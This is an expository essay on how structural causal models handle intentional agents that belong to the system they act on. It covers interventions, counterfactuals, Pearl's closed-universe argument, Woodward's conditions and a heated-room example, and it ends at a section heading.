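# Modelling intentional agents in structural causal models when the agent belongs to the system it acts on

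## What a structural causal model is and what it assumes about the outside

A structural causal model (SCM) is a mathematical description of what causes what in a system. It consists of a set of variables, a function that computes each variable's value from the others, and random noise that represents everything left out. Epidemiologists, economists and machine-learning researchers use SCMs to work out what a drug or a tax would do, which correlations alone cannot show. The approach goes back to genetics in the 1920s and econometrics in the 1940s, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed most of its present form.

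In a structural causal model (SCM), actions come from outside the model. Someone sets a variable to a value, and the model gives the consequences without representing who acted or why. This suits an experimenter who assigns treatments by tossing a coin, but it is much less suited to an intentional agent, meaning someone or something that observes the system, acts on it to bring about an effect, and is in turn shaped by it.

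Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define an SCM as a tuple ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩:

- V is the set of endogenous variables, whose values the model's functions determine.
- U is the set of exogenous variables, the noise or background quantities that factors outside the model determine.
- F contains one function for each endogenous variable, vᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ). Here paᵢ stands for the variable's parents, the other endogenous variables on which it directly depends, and uᵢ for its noise.
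- P(U) is a probability distribution over the exogenous variables.

Each function is the mechanism that determines its variable. Given values drawn for the noise, running the functions in order gives every endogenous variable a value, and repeating this many times produces the distribution that a passive observer would see. Bareinboim and colleagues describe P(U), the distribution of the noise, as summarising the state of the world outside the phenomenon of interest, and it is the only part of the tuple that concerns the outside.

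### A multiplier and an adder

The smallest useful example comes from Pearl (2009), in *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, the printed version of a lecture from 1996. A circuit has two components. One doubles its input, the other adds 1:

Y = 2X
Z = Y + 1

The value of X comes from outside the model. The model's graph has an arrow to each variable from each of its parents, so the graph here is X → Y → Z. When X = 3, the circuit gives Y = 6 and Z = 7.

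Now somebody reaches into the circuit and sets Y to 0. The multiplier no longer determines Y, so we replace its equation, Y = 2X, with Y = 0. The adder stays the same and now gives Z = 1, while X is still 3. This operation is called an intervention and is written do(Y = 0). It replaces the mechanism of Y with a constant and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. In the graph, the arrows into Y disappear.

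The same two equations can be rewritten as Y = Z − 1 and X = Y/2, which have the same solutions, including X = 3, Y = 6 and Z = 7. But read as a circuit, they are now Z → Y → X, so do(Y = 0) strikes out Y = Z − 1. X becomes 0, and Z keeps whatever value the outside gives it. Further algebra gives 2X − 2Y + Z = 1 and 2X + 2Y − 3Z = −3, again with the same solutions. Nobody can compute do(Y = 0) from this pair because, in Pearl's words, "there is no such thing as 'the equation for Y.'"

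So an SCM contains more than its equations. Pearl lists three additions: a line between what is in the model and what is out, the assumption that each equation stands for an independent mechanism, and the reading of interventions as surgery on those mechanisms. Where the surgeon comes from is left open. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), the philosopher James Woodward thinks of an intervention as a process that operates independently of the other variables in the model, while David Lewis's approach would make it a minor miracle. Either will do for the circuit. (Pearl also remarks that a model of the entire universe would leave no room for interventions.)

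A mechanism change replaces a mechanism with another function instead of a constant. For example, if the new component triples its input, then Y = 3X, and for X = 3 the adder gives Z = 10. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, calls replacement with a constant a hard intervention and replacement with a function that keeps at least one of the old inputs a soft one. Papers differ on which inputs the new function may use. Beretta allows only inputs that the old function already had. Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, a proposal for bringing agents' aims into SCMs, set the same limit for a "well-behaved" change. The definition in *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) gives the new function its own parent set, which can include new inputs. The difference matters for agents because a rule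 that sets Y based on Z gives Y a new input that is downstream of Y itself.

In one of Pearl's examples, the modeller treats a government as part of the model when fitting it, but as acting from outside when using it. An official wants to know what a new tax rate would do to the economy. In the years that supplied the data, governments raised and lowered taxes in response to economic conditions and political pressure, so taxation was an endogenous variable with its own mechanism. To evaluate the new rate, the official has to cut the link from those influences to taxation and set the rate directly.

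### What the graph implies about data

Real components are noisy. Let X = U₁, Y = 2X + U₂ and Z = Y + 1 + U₃, where the three noise terms are independent and U₂ and U₃ average zero. The graph is still X → Y → Z, but we can now use data to test its implication that someone who has measured Y learns nothing more about Z by also measuring X.

The general rule, called the Markov condition, is that variables the graph separates must be independent in the data. For graphs without loops, this is equivalent to each variable being independent of its non-descendants, given its parents. The joint distribution for the circuit then splits into P(x) · P(y | x) · P(z | y), with one factor per mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Pearl and Thomas Verma with proving that the condition holds whenever a model has no loops and its noise terms are independent. The condition cannot identify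 the circuit, because the reversed graph Z → Y → X implies the same independence. The two graphs imply different results only when somebody intervenes.

A set of known variables separates two others when it blocks every path between them in the graph. Whether it blocks a path depends partly on the path's colliders. A collider is a common effect of two variables, such as C in A → C ← B. If A and B are the results of two independent dice rolls and C is their sum, anyone who knows that the sum is 7 can work out one result from the other. Knowing a common effect therefore creates a dependence between its causes, whereas knowing a common cause, or the middle variable of a chain, removes one. Accordingly, a set blocks a path if it contains some non-collider on the path, or if the path has a collider and neither that collider nor any of its descendants is in the set.

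A confounder is a common cause of an action and its outcome. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital where some patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Only resistant patients develop a certain symptom, and physicians mostly give the drug to patients who show it. Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of the others. But if a health official makes everybody take it, written do(drug = 1), 25% survive, compared with 40% if nobody takes it. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest, who are three quarters of the population. Resistance affects both who gets the drug and who survives, so the raw comparison mixes the effect of resistance with the effect of the drug.

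The physicians in this hospital are agents who look at the patient and then act for a purpose. The model works well with them in it because their habit can be written as one more function, but it doesn't represent their purpose.

### Counterfactuals and the twin model

An intervention concerns what would happen in general, whereas a counterfactual concerns one case that has already happened. Suppose a single run of the noisy circuit gave X = 3, Y = 7 and Z = 7. Calculating what Z would have been in that run had Y been 0 takes three steps.

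1. Infer the noise. From Y = 2X + U₂ it follows that U₂ = 1, and from Z = Y + 1 + U₃ that U₃ = −1.
2. Intervene. Replace the mechanism of Y by the constant 0.
3. Recompute with the same noise. Z = 0 + 1 − 1 = 0.

A plain do(Y = 0), without knowledge of the run, predicts that Z will be 1 on average. The counterfactual answer is 0 because it carries over what was peculiar to that run. (In most models the observations leave some doubt about the noise, and the first step yields a distribution instead of a number.)

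Beretta gives a medical case in which the two kinds of answer conflict. Nine patients in ten do well if they get a drug and badly if they don't, and for the other one in ten the reverse is true. Prescribing the drug is clearly right, but a treated patient who does badly must be in that smaller group and would have done well without it.

Alexander Balke and Pearl found a way to put both courses of events into a single model. The twin model contains two copies of the endogenous variables and one set of noise terms that feeds both. For the run above it looks like this, with primes for the second copy:

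```
what happened:              X  →  Y  →  Z
                            ↑     ↑     ↑
shared noise:               U₁    U₂    U₃
                            ↓           ↓
what would have happened:   X′    0  →  Z′
```

*Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) formally defines the twin as having mechanisms (f(x, e), f(x′, e)), where both copies share the same function f and the same noise e. The intervention then changes only one copy.

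Counterfactuals require stronger assumptions than interventions do. Bongers and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the statistician Philip Dawid. In it, each patient has two noise terms, one that fixes the outcome with treatment and one that fixes it without, and ρ is the correlation between them. A randomised trial can reveal how each term is distributed but never ρ, because no patient is in both arms. The counterfactual answer depends on ρ, so two models can make the same predictions for every possible experiment but give different answers about what would have happened to a given patient in the other arm. Any account of agents that relies on twin models has this problem.

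### Three assumptions that close the system

Compagno and Zennaro describe an SCM as representing a system in isolation, where the endogenous variables behave as a closed mechanistic system and the exogenous variables are random processes independent of it. This isolation depends on three separate assumptions, and some are easier to give up than others.

The noise terms are assumed to be independent of one another, which means that no hidden common cause connects two variables in the model. This property is called causal sufficiency, and *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) treats it as the standard case. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate a violation with a model in which two dice are the noise and only their sum and difference are endogenous. No arrow runs between the sum and the difference. Learning that the sum is 2 raises the probability of a zero difference from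 1/6 to 1, while do(sum = 2), which amounts to misreporting the sum, leaves it at 1/6. Modellers represent such cases by drawing a double-headed arrow between the two variables. The separation rule still works on the enlarged graph, but some causal effects can no longer be worked out from observation.

A structural causal model assumes that each mechanism stays the same when another changes, a property usually called modularity. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) illustrates it with a garden hose: turning the hose on wets the ground but doesn't change how rain wets the ground. The same paper points out that do-calculus, Pearl's set of rules for turning questions about interventions into questions about observed data, requires modularity. The Markov condition does not guarantee modularity. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) treats modularity as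 a commitment logically prior to the factorisation into one term per mechanism. The two circuits show why, since data that factorise along one graph also factorise along its reverse.

Whether modularity holds in a real system is an empirical question. In the mathematics, do(Y = 0) leaves the adder unchanged by definition, but a real adder might change when somebody intervenes on Y. Beretta gives biological cases where modularity fails. An immune system's response to a virus changes with past exposure. A virus suppressed by vaccination may evolve to escape the vaccine, which alters a mechanism that the intervention didn't target. Neither the immune system nor the virus has intentions, so modularity can fail for anything that adapts, not only for agents.

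The third assumption is that there are no causal loops. Without loops, the noise always determines a unique value for every variable. If we wire the output of the noiseless circuit back to its input, so that X = Z, the equations still have a solution, X = −1. But if we also replace the multiplier with a component that passes its input through unchanged, they require X = X + 1, which no number satisfies. Bongers and colleagues prove that a model with loops may have one solution, several or none, and that an intervention can remove a solution that existed before. *Establishing Markov Equivalence in Cyclic Directed Graphs* (2023) notes that the ordinary Markov condition also fails in general for models with loops, as Peter Spirtes showed in the 1990s. There is a workable theory of such models, but it needs extra conditions at almost every step.

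An agent who watches the system and acts for an effect challenges all three assumptions. Suppose an operator controls Y, can see the disturbance U₃ in the adder, and wants to keep Z at 7. The operator sets Y to 6 − U₃, so the action depends on the state of the system. If the modeller counts the operator as part of the noise on Y, that noise is no longer independent of the noise on Z. If the adder is then replaced with one that adds 2, the operator notices and switches to 5 − U₃, so changing one mechanism has changed another. Asked why Y has its value, the operator will answer that it keeps Z at 7. But Z is an effect of Y, so an arrow drawn to match that answer would run backwards, from Z to Y, and create a cycle. Ordinary actions work the same way, such as turning on a heater because the room would otherwise be cold.

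## A model of the whole universe, with nobody left outside to intervene

The operator who holds Z at 7 causes trouble partly because the modeller left the operator out. An obvious remedy is to add the operator, with a variable for what the operator sees and a function for the response. But other things may influence the operator, and they would need variables too. In the 1996 lecture, Pearl follows this process to a model that includes everything, and concedes that such a model has no causes in it.

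### Russell's challenge

The concession is part of an answer to the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who argued in 1913 that advanced sciences do without the notion of cause. Newton's law f = ma shows why. Anyone who knows two of the three quantities can work out the third, and the law can equally well be written as a = f/m or m = f/a. Yet people say that force causes acceleration and never that acceleration causes force, a distinction that nothing in the equation supports.

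Pearl answers that testing whether A causes B means removing the equation for A, while testing whether B causes A means removing the equation for B. The equations of physics can therefore be symmetric while causation has a direction. Pearl imagines Russell objecting that there is only one model of the world, consisting of all the equations of physics. Pearl accepts this and says that in a model of the entire universe, "causality disappears because interventions disappear". Scientists rarely run into the problem because they study one piece of the universe and treat the rest as background, and this boundary lets them talk about interventions from outside.

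The lecture illustrates the point with a drawing by Descartes of a hand and an eye. The whole scene is a mass of particles obeying symmetric equations. If the modeller studies only the part with the object, the hand acts from outside, and its motion causes a light ray to change angle. If the modeller studies only the brain, the light ray comes from outside and causes the hand to move.

The variables in this reversal have no dates, so it does not reverse an arrow between the same two events. The hand moves, the ray changes a moment later, and then the hand moves again. The two choices of boundary pick out successive stretches of this loop. There is also a physical reason to doubt that the boundary alone fixes the direction. According to *Reflections on the Asymmetry of Causation*, wherever entropy increases with time, the pathways that interventions could use carry influence only into the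 future. This asymmetry is objective, but it appears only in coarse, large-scale descriptions of the world.

### Does the argument work?

Pearl's reasoning about the universe has three premises and a conclusion:

1. X causes Y only if some possible intervention on X would change Y.
2. An intervention on a system has to come from outside the system.
3. Nothing is outside the universe.
4. So no intervention on the universe is possible, and in a model of the universe nothing causes anything.

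The second premise is the weak one. Mathematically, do(Y = 0) makes sense however much of the world the model covers, and whether or not anything could carry it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* calls this undemanding notion a "setting intervention" and contrasts it with interventions that must be possible in some further sense. Pearl's remark about the universe seems to need the latter.

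Woodward does not require an intervention to be physically possible. Anything massive enough to move the moon might also pull on the sea, so perhaps no physical process could change the moon's pull and nothing else. He still accepts that the moon's gravity causes the tides, because we can use Newton's theory to work out what the tides would do if the moon's pull alone changed.

In *Can Interventionists be Neo-Russellians?*, Reutlinger uses this leniency to argue against the second premise. Imagine a universe of particles that obey Newton's laws, with nothing outside it. The laws still determine what would happen if an additional particle appeared and changed the velocity of one of the others. A closed system therefore allows hypothetical interventions, and Woodward requires only that interventions be logically possible. Reutlinger also finds the argument circular. A system counts as open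 if outside causes can reach it, so we can't use openness to explain how causation arises in a world whose fundamental laws contain no causation.

Some epidemiologists hold that obesity has no well-defined effect on mortality, because the result depends on whether people lose weight through diet or through exercise. In a later paper, *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018), Pearl replies that causal relations exist independently of anyone's interventions, and that the do-operator simulates an experiment by "Lady Nature", who can change body fat without touching anything else. This is hard to reconcile with the lecture, because causal relations that don't depend on interventions should survive in a model that leaves no room for any.

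So the argument doesn't show that a closed universe has no causes, but it does leave a practical problem for anyone inside. Reutlinger's extra particle has no history in the universe it disturbs, whereas an agent who wonders what its own action would do is already one of the particles, and the equations cover what it does.

### Acting and letting things happen

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright connected causation with interference in *Explanation and Understanding* (1971), 25 years before Pearl's lecture. He starts from small systems, each a fragment of the world with an initial state and a limited number of ways to develop. Such a system is closed if nothing outside it brings about its later states. An agent sets the system going by producing an initial state that would not have come about by itself, and the system then runs alone. For von Wright, to think of a relation as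 causal is to think of it "under the aspect of (possible) action" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *An Early Version of an Agency Theory*).

*A Counterfactual View of Intention* (Compagno, 2024) draws on two further passages from von Wright. In the 1971 book, von Wright distinguishes observing, where I let things happen, from acting, where I make them happen, and adds that nobody can do both to the same thing on the same occasion. In a text from 1972, he applies this to murder. Saying that somebody murdered a man means that the victim is dead because of an agent, and implies that he would otherwise still be alive. Von Wright calls this implication the counterfactual element in action.

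The do-operator has no such element. In the circuit with X = 3, the multiplier makes Y equal 6. If somebody clamps Y at 6, that is a valid do(Y = 6), but by von Wright's standard the person hasn't made Y equal 6, because it would have been 6 anyway. Someone who clamps Y at 0 has made it 0, because it would otherwise have been 6. We can't tell these cases apart from the model after surgery, because the surgery deleted Y = 2X, the equation that gave the value Y would have had. To describe an action in von Wright's sense, we need both the old equation and the constant that replaced it.

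None of this requires agents to stand outside nature. In lectures from 1972, quoted in Information Philosopher's *G. H. von Wright*, von Wright argued that determinism is compatible with action.

### In the world and in the model

An agent can be part of a system in two senses. It is in the world with the system if the two influence each other. It is in the model if the model has a variable for the agent's action and a function that computes its value.

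If the modeller of the noisy circuit leaves the operator out of the model, the noise terms depend on each other through an ordinary hidden common cause. The modeller can deal with this in the usual ways, by measuring what the operator sees or by having somebody take over the controls and set Y by tossing a coin.

Now suppose the person at the controls tosses a coin and ignores the circuit. The modeller can add the toss to the model as a variable C with an arrow to Y. This agent is in the model but doesn't react to the system. That creates no difficulty, because C has no causes among the other variables, so seeing that the coin came up heads and making it come up heads have the same consequences for Y and Z.

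The difficulty arises when the operator is part of the model and is also the one who intervenes. If the model includes the reacting operator, Y has the function 6 − U₃. To ask what would happen if the operator set Y to 0, the modeller applies do(Y = 0), which replaces this function with the constant 0, since Y can't have both mechanisms at once. This removes everything the model contained about what the operator sees and does, so the remaining model describes a Y that something else has set to 0. If the modeller keeps the function instead, the operator stays in the model, but Y equals 0 only when U₃ is 6.

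The hospital example shows why modellers seldom notice this problem. The physicians are part of the model, but the analysis still works because a health official outside the model can override them. If the model also includes the official, and then whatever influences the official, eventually nobody is left outside to intervene.

An agent who uses the model to decide what to do has a further problem. *Author Response to Commentaries*, a reply to critics of a paper on self-reference and time, defends the claim that any system representing the world from within meets "interference", which has its purest form in self-reference. For example, if the model contains a prediction of the agent's choice, the agent can look up the prediction and do something else. (Whether agents should treat their own decisions as interventions is a separate dispute in decision theory.)

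### Interventions without agents

Woodward avoids the question of who intervenes by defining an intervention through its causal properties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a process I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions:

- M1: I is the only cause of X, so the usual causes of X no longer affect it.
- M2: I does not cause Y by a route that misses X.
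- M3: Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that misses X.
- M4: I leaves all other causes of Y as they were, apart from those on the path from I through X to Y.

Low air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and brings storms, but the reading has no effect on the weather. Suppose pressure is low on half of all days, and storms follow on 80% of those days and on 10% of the others. An experimenter checks the pressure on another instrument and freely chooses to set the barometer's dial to match. Storms then follow 80% of the low settings and 10% of the high ones, as if the dial controlled the weather.

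M1 holds here because the dial no longer responds to the air. M2 holds because the experimenter has no other way of producing storms, and M4 holds because the experimenter leaves the pressure alone. M3 fails because the pressure causes the experimenter's choice and also affects the storms without going through the dial. If the experimenter chooses the setting by tossing a coin instead, M3 holds, and storms follow 45% of the time, whichever way the dial is set.

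The operator of the circuit also violates M3, since U₃ both determines the setting of Y and affects Z directly. An agent can satisfy M3, for example by setting the dial according to the day of the week, provided the day is unrelated to storms. But an agent who acts for the sake of Y has good reason to look at whatever else affects Y, and doing so violates M3.

Weakening M1 doesn't help. In a soft intervention of the kind Frederick Eberhardt and Richard Scheines studied, experimenters might give people random amounts of money on top of their usual income. The usual causes of income still affect it, but the extra money still has to be uncorrelated with those causes.

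Woodward's conditions classify actions well. They show why an experimenter's free choice doesn't guarantee a good experiment, and they allow a natural process without people to count as an intervention. They are openly circular in that they use the word "cause", but they don't presuppose the relation between X and Y that the experiment is meant to test. They are limited for the present problem because they only disqualify the reacting agent. Under them, a purposeful action that fails M3 is a bad experiment, but they don't specify what kind of action it is instead.

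### Causation from the agent's point of view

Peter Menzies and Huw Price took the opposite course in 1993 and defined causation through agents. In their agency theory, A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. Effective means that it makes B more probable, and the agent calculates this probability by supposing that A starts with a free act and has no earlier history. Someone who supposes this about a low barometer reading learns nothing about the weather from it, so the reading doesn't cause storms. Pearl's concession is unsurprising on this theory, because a description of the entire universe from nobody's point of view contains no one choosing means to an end.

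The standard objection is that this is circular, because bringing something about already means causing it. Menzies and Price answered with a comparison to colour. A theory that explains "red" as "looks red to normal observers" isn't circular if people can learn what "looks red" means by being shown red things. They argued that everyone likewise has experience, from early childhood, of doing one thing and thereby achieving another. People can learn from this what it is to bring something about, without first having a concept of cause.

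Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, now prefers a different answer to the charge of circularity. The theory should explain why creatures that act came to talk about causes, and leave aside what causation is. An anthropologist who gives this explanation may use causal concepts freely, as long as the people under study didn't need them to start talking about causes. Price admits that neither answer would satisfy somebody who wants to know what a world must contain to have causation in it, and for that question the charge of circularity stands.

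In *Causation, Agency, and Independence*, Hausman (1997) also rejects agency theories because they are human-centred and limited in scope. For example, friction between continental plates caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, but no agent can move the plates. Menzies and Price replied that seismologists can manipulate simulations that resemble the plates in the essential respects. The Stanford entry objects that a simulation resembles the plates in the right way only if the same causal processes are at work in both, so the reply relies on the notion of causation that agency theories were supposed to explain.

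The barometer does more damage. The experimenter who matches the dial to the pressure acts freely in any ordinary sense, and the dial still predicts storms. To exclude the case, the theory must require that a free act owe nothing to the pressure, which is close to M3 and has little to do with freedom. Agents are central to what "cause" means in this theory, but it supposes that their acts have no causes of their own. That is the same cut that do() makes. (Price counts von Wright as a forerunner of the agency theory, while Popa, in *Causation in Contemporary Perspective*, places von Wright closer to Woodward, because von Wright also models causal systems on controlled experiments.)

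### The intervention as part of the model

Philip Dawid and other statisticians put the intervention into the model as a regime indicator, a switch that shows who or what is setting a variable. In an example from Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025), in *Position*, that fits this approach, people with headaches of severity Z choose a dose of aspirin T, and the headache lasts for a time Y. People with worse headaches take more aspirin.

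The switch, F, has an arrow to T. F is "idle" when people choose their own dose and has the value t when somebody assigns them the dose t. The model gives the probabilities of everything else for each value of F, but F itself has no probability distribution.

With the switch in place, the causal assumptions become statements about what stays the same across regimes. Here there are two. Severity has the same distribution in every regime, and duration depends on severity and dose in the same way no matter who chose the dose. It follows that

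P(y | F = t) = Σ_z P(y | t, z, F = idle) · P(z | F = idle).

Everything on the right-hand side of the formula comes from data on people who chose for themselves, so it predicts the result of an assignment that nobody has yet made. The assumptions are explicit, but they may be false. The second assumption fails if people respond differently to a dose because a doctor chose it.

The model doesn't include whoever operates the switch. It can't express that doctors step in more often when headaches are severe, because it assigns no probability to F. A modeller could add one and draw an arrow from Z to F, but F would then be an ordinary variable with a mechanism, and the distribution of severity would no longer be the same in every regime. The modeller would also need another variable to describe what patients were inclined to take before anyone stepped in.

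Mlodozeniec and colleagues go further and argue that ordinary probability can answer every causal question, with no special operator, provided the model covers all the situations of interest. In their example, the aspirin dose is T = Zᵃ · ε₁ and the headache's duration is Y = Zᵇ · ε₂ / Tᶜ, where Z is the headache's initial severity, ε₁ and ε₂ are noise, and c measures how well aspirin works. With the values they use for a plot (a = 1.5, b = 2.68, c = 1), people who take twice the dose have headaches that last about one and a half times as long, because their headaches were worse to begin with.

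To find the effect of assigning a dose, they add a second set of variables, Z\*, T\* and Y\*, for the world in which somebody assigns it. Severity has the same distribution as before, and duration depends on severity and dose in the same way. The dose T\* equals the assigned value t\* whatever the severity. By ordinary probability theory, the expected duration is then proportional to 1/t\*ᶜ, so doubling the assigned dose halves the expected duration when c = 1. The do-operator is a convenient shorthand for such a two-world model.

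This removes one version of the puzzle about the universe. Nobody has to be outside the model, because the world with the intervention is just more variables under the same joint distribution. But data from the world without the intervention don't show which parts of it carry over to the world with the intervention. The modeller has to decide that, and the decision contains the causal knowledge that Pearl represents with arrows. Mlodozeniec and colleagues think their disagreement with Pearl is mainly about words, which seems right.

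Their method can also handle an agent who reacts. If a doctor prescribes more aspirin for worse headaches, the modeller can replace the fixed dose with a rule that computes T\* from Z\*. But the modeller has to supply that rule, and the joint distribution doesn't distinguish a doctor who wants to shorten headaches from one who wants to sell aspirin if both prescribe alike.

### Starting from what an agent can do

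Woodward's conditions are circular in practice, because to check whether an action is an intervention on X alone, we already need to know a good deal about what causes what. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2024), in *A phenomenological account for causality in terms of elementary actions*, propose starting with a list of elementary actions, the simple things that somebody can do to the system, and deriving the causal order from it. Relative to the list, X causes Y if the list contains only actions that change X but preserve the relation between X and Y, and actions that preserve X but change that relation.

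One of their examples is a hutch of rabbits, where one variable is the total food eaten in a day and the other is the amount eaten per rabbit. The keeper can add or remove rabbits, provide more or less food, or give the rabbits an appetiser.

Suppose a keeper has four rabbits and plenty of food, and each rabbit eats 100 grams. Adding a fifth rabbit raises the total eaten from 400 to 500 grams and leaves the amount per rabbit at 100, while giving the rabbits an appetiser raises both. The keeper can therefore change the total without changing the amount per rabbit, but not the reverse, so the amount per rabbit is the cause of the total. If there are only 300 grams of food, adding a fifth rabbit leaves the total at 300 and lowers the amount per rabbit from 75 to 60, while adding food raises both, so the total is the cause of the amount per rabbit.

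Dating the variables explained away the reversal in Descartes's drawing, but that doesn't help here, because both variables refer to the same day. For variables like these, which are common in economics, Pearl's claim that causal direction depends on how we divide up the world looks much stronger. The direction depends on which actions are available at the boundary.

The result depends on which actions count as elementary, and Janzing and Garrido Mejia admit that this choice is debatable. In one case they reach the odd conclusion that the balance of a savings account causes the balance of a current account, because the owner can move money between the two but makes deposits and withdrawals only through the current account. They also assume that external actors carry out the actions without being influenced by the state of the system. The definition therefore doesn't cover a keeper who buys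 another rabbit whenever there is food left over.

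## A heater that somebody keeps switching on

A household with a heater resembles the keeper who buys another rabbit whenever there is food left over, because it looks at the state of things before it acts. Compagno and Zennaro use a heated room to compare several ways of putting such an agent into a structural causal model. Their model has three variables:

- W, the weather, is 0 when it is cold outside and 1 when it is warm.
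- H, the heater, is 0 when it is off and 1 when it is on.
- T is the temperature of the room.

Warm weather and the heater both raise the temperature, so the graph is W → T ← H, with no arrow between the weather and the heater. In their simulation, T = W + H apart from a tiny amount of noise, so we can read 0 as cold, 1 as comfortable and 2 as too hot. They imagine that somebody has collected four observations:

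| Weather W | Temperature T | Heater H |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

The room is always comfortable, and the heater is on exactly when the weather is cold. The graph implies that the weather and the heater are independent, so the data violate the Markov condition.

Compagno describes the household as controlling for a collider. By holding the common effect T fixed, the household creates a dependence between the two causes. But a researcher can create the same dependence without any agent in the house. Suppose three days in four are cold and the heater comes on at random half of the time. If the researcher records only the days when the room is comfortable, the record will contain cold days with the heater on (3/8 of all days) and warm days with the heater off (1/8), the same three-to-one ratio as in the table.

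Compagno and Zennaro consider two other explanations: the graph lacks an arrow between the weather and the heater, or somebody is acting on the heater. They choose the second by assuming that the graph is right and the noise terms are independent. The table alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

### The agent as noise

The least disruptive way to represent the household is to leave it outside the model and adjust the heater's noise. The weather is cold in three rows out of four, so the modeller lets the heater come on with probability 3/4. If the noise terms remain independent, there are four possible outcomes:

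| | Heater on | Heater off |
|---|---|---|
| Cold weather | 9/16, comfortable | 3/16, cold |
| Warm weather | 3/16, too hot | 1/16, comfortable |

The room is comfortable in 10 cases out of 16, or 62.5%. Changing how often the heater comes on doesn't solve the problem. If it comes on with probability q, the room is comfortable with probability 0.75q + 0.25(1 − q), which is highest, at 75%, when the heater is always on.

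(Four rows are weak evidence, though. With independent noise, four comfortable rooms in a row would still turn up about 15% of the time. Twenty in a row would turn up less than once in 10,000 tries.)

The modeller can do better by correlating the noise terms. If the weather's noise is 1 with probability 1/4 and the heater's noise is always the opposite, then the heater is on exactly when it is cold, T is always 1, and the model reproduces the data perfectly. Compagno and Zennaro accept that correlated noise might answer some of their objections to this approach, though not the objection that it leaves no way to reason about what the agent intends.

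Nothing in the model explains the correlation. A household that dislikes the cold would produce it, but so would a timer that somebody had programmed from the weather forecast, or an outdoor sensor wired to the boiler. The model also wrongly predicts what happens if somebody warms the air around the house, which is do(W = 1). This changes W but not the heater's noise, so in the model the heater still comes on three times out of four and overheats the room, whereas a real household would leave it off.

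### The agent as a variable

A more common approach is to give the agent's intention its own variable, I. The household checks the temperature, forms an intention and sets the heater, so the new arrows are T → I → H. This explains the dependence in the data, because the weather now affects the heater through the temperature. It also lets the modeller show what the household cares about, by drawing an arrow to I from the temperature but not from, say, the electricity bill.

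But the heater also affects the temperature, so the graph now contains the loop H → T → I → H. Let I be 1 when the room is cold and 0 otherwise, and let H = I. On a warm day, T is at least 1, so the heater stays off and T = 1. On a cold day, T = H. If the heater is off, the room is cold, so the household wants the heater on. If the heater is on, the room is comfortable, so the household wants it off. The equations therefore have no solution on cold days, which are the only days when the household acts.

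Compagno concludes from loops like this that intentions can't be ordinary variables in a causal model. An intention has to respond to the effect the agent wants, so if it also caused that effect, the effect would help determine its own cause.

In *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, the online edition of a 1994 conference paper, Pearl (2013) objects to including agents as variables for a more practical reason, which is that the modeller has to anticipate every action anyone might take. A model of the heated room would need nodes for lighting a fire, opening a window and borrowing a second heater. A model for circuit diagnosis would need a node for every component an engineer might replace. Pearl prefers to leave actions out of the graph and calculate their effects from the mechanisms they override.

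### The agent as a policy

A policy is the rule an agent uses to turn what it observes into an action. A causal model can represent a policy as a mechanism change. Here, the rule H = 1 − W replaces the heater's old mechanism, which was only noise, so the heater is on when it is cold (W = 0) and off when it is warm (W = 1).

For a rule g that sets X according to another variable Z, Pearl derives

P(y | do(X = g(Z))) = Σ_z P(y | do(X = g(z)), z) · P(z).

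The formula works out the effect of the rule's action for each possible value of Z, then averages the results. For the heater, Z is the weather. On cold days, which have probability 3/4, the rule turns the heater on and the room is comfortable. On warm days, which have probability 1/4, the rule leaves the heater off and the room is also comfortable. The probability of a comfortable room is therefore 100%, as in the data.

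The derivation requires that Z not be a descendant of X, meaning that the action must not affect the variable the rule uses. Otherwise Z would no longer have its old distribution P(z) once the rule was in force. In the lecture slides *Causal Inference with Graphical Models*, Peña justifies this condition on the grounds that the agent measures Z before acting. The weather meets this condition because heaters don't change the weather.

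The formula does not apply to the room temperature, because the heater changes it. Suppose the room is cold (T = 0) on three days in four when the heater is left off, and the rule is to turn the heater on when T = 0. Under this rule, the formula would still count the room as cold on three days in four, even though the heater has just warmed it. Pearl notes that an action that removes its own precondition calls for a model with variables indexed by time, and a thermostat is the standard example.

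The same method works for imperfect policies. If the household forgets the heater on one cold day in ten, the room is comfortable 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 = 92.5% of the time. Pearl also allows rules that override a mechanism only under some condition. For example, the household could switch the heater on when it is cold and otherwise leave its usual mechanism in place, which is closer to how people treat heaters.

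Estimating the effect of a policy from data can be harder than estimating the effect of a constant setting. A constant is a rule that ignores its input, so any method that works for all rules works for constants. A method that works for constants may not work for all rules, because conditioning on Z may create new dependencies, as it does when Z is a collider. *Identifying Dynamic Sequential Plans* (2012) shows that we can evaluate a sequence of such rules if we can work out from the data both how the actions affect the outcome, given what the agent observes, and how they affect the observations. It also shows that this condition isn't necessary. The four rows have a simpler problem, which is that they contain no cold day with the heater off. Without the equation T = W + H, we can't tell from them what a lazier household would experience.

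The policy's main weakness is that T doesn't appear in H = 1 − W. A household that wants a comfortable room has the same rule as one that only wants to stop its pipes from freezing. To represent the aim, the modeller has to add a way of scoring the results. There are four rules that set the heater according to the weather, and they differ in how often they make the room comfortable:

| Rule | Comfortable |
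|---|---|
| Heater always off | 25% |
| Heater always on | 75% |
| Heater on only in warm weather | 0% |
| Heater on only in cold weather | 100% |

An agent who wants comfort and understands the house will choose the last rule. Influence diagrams, which add decisions and scores to a causal graph, are built for this kind of calculation.

### Seven requirements and a verdict

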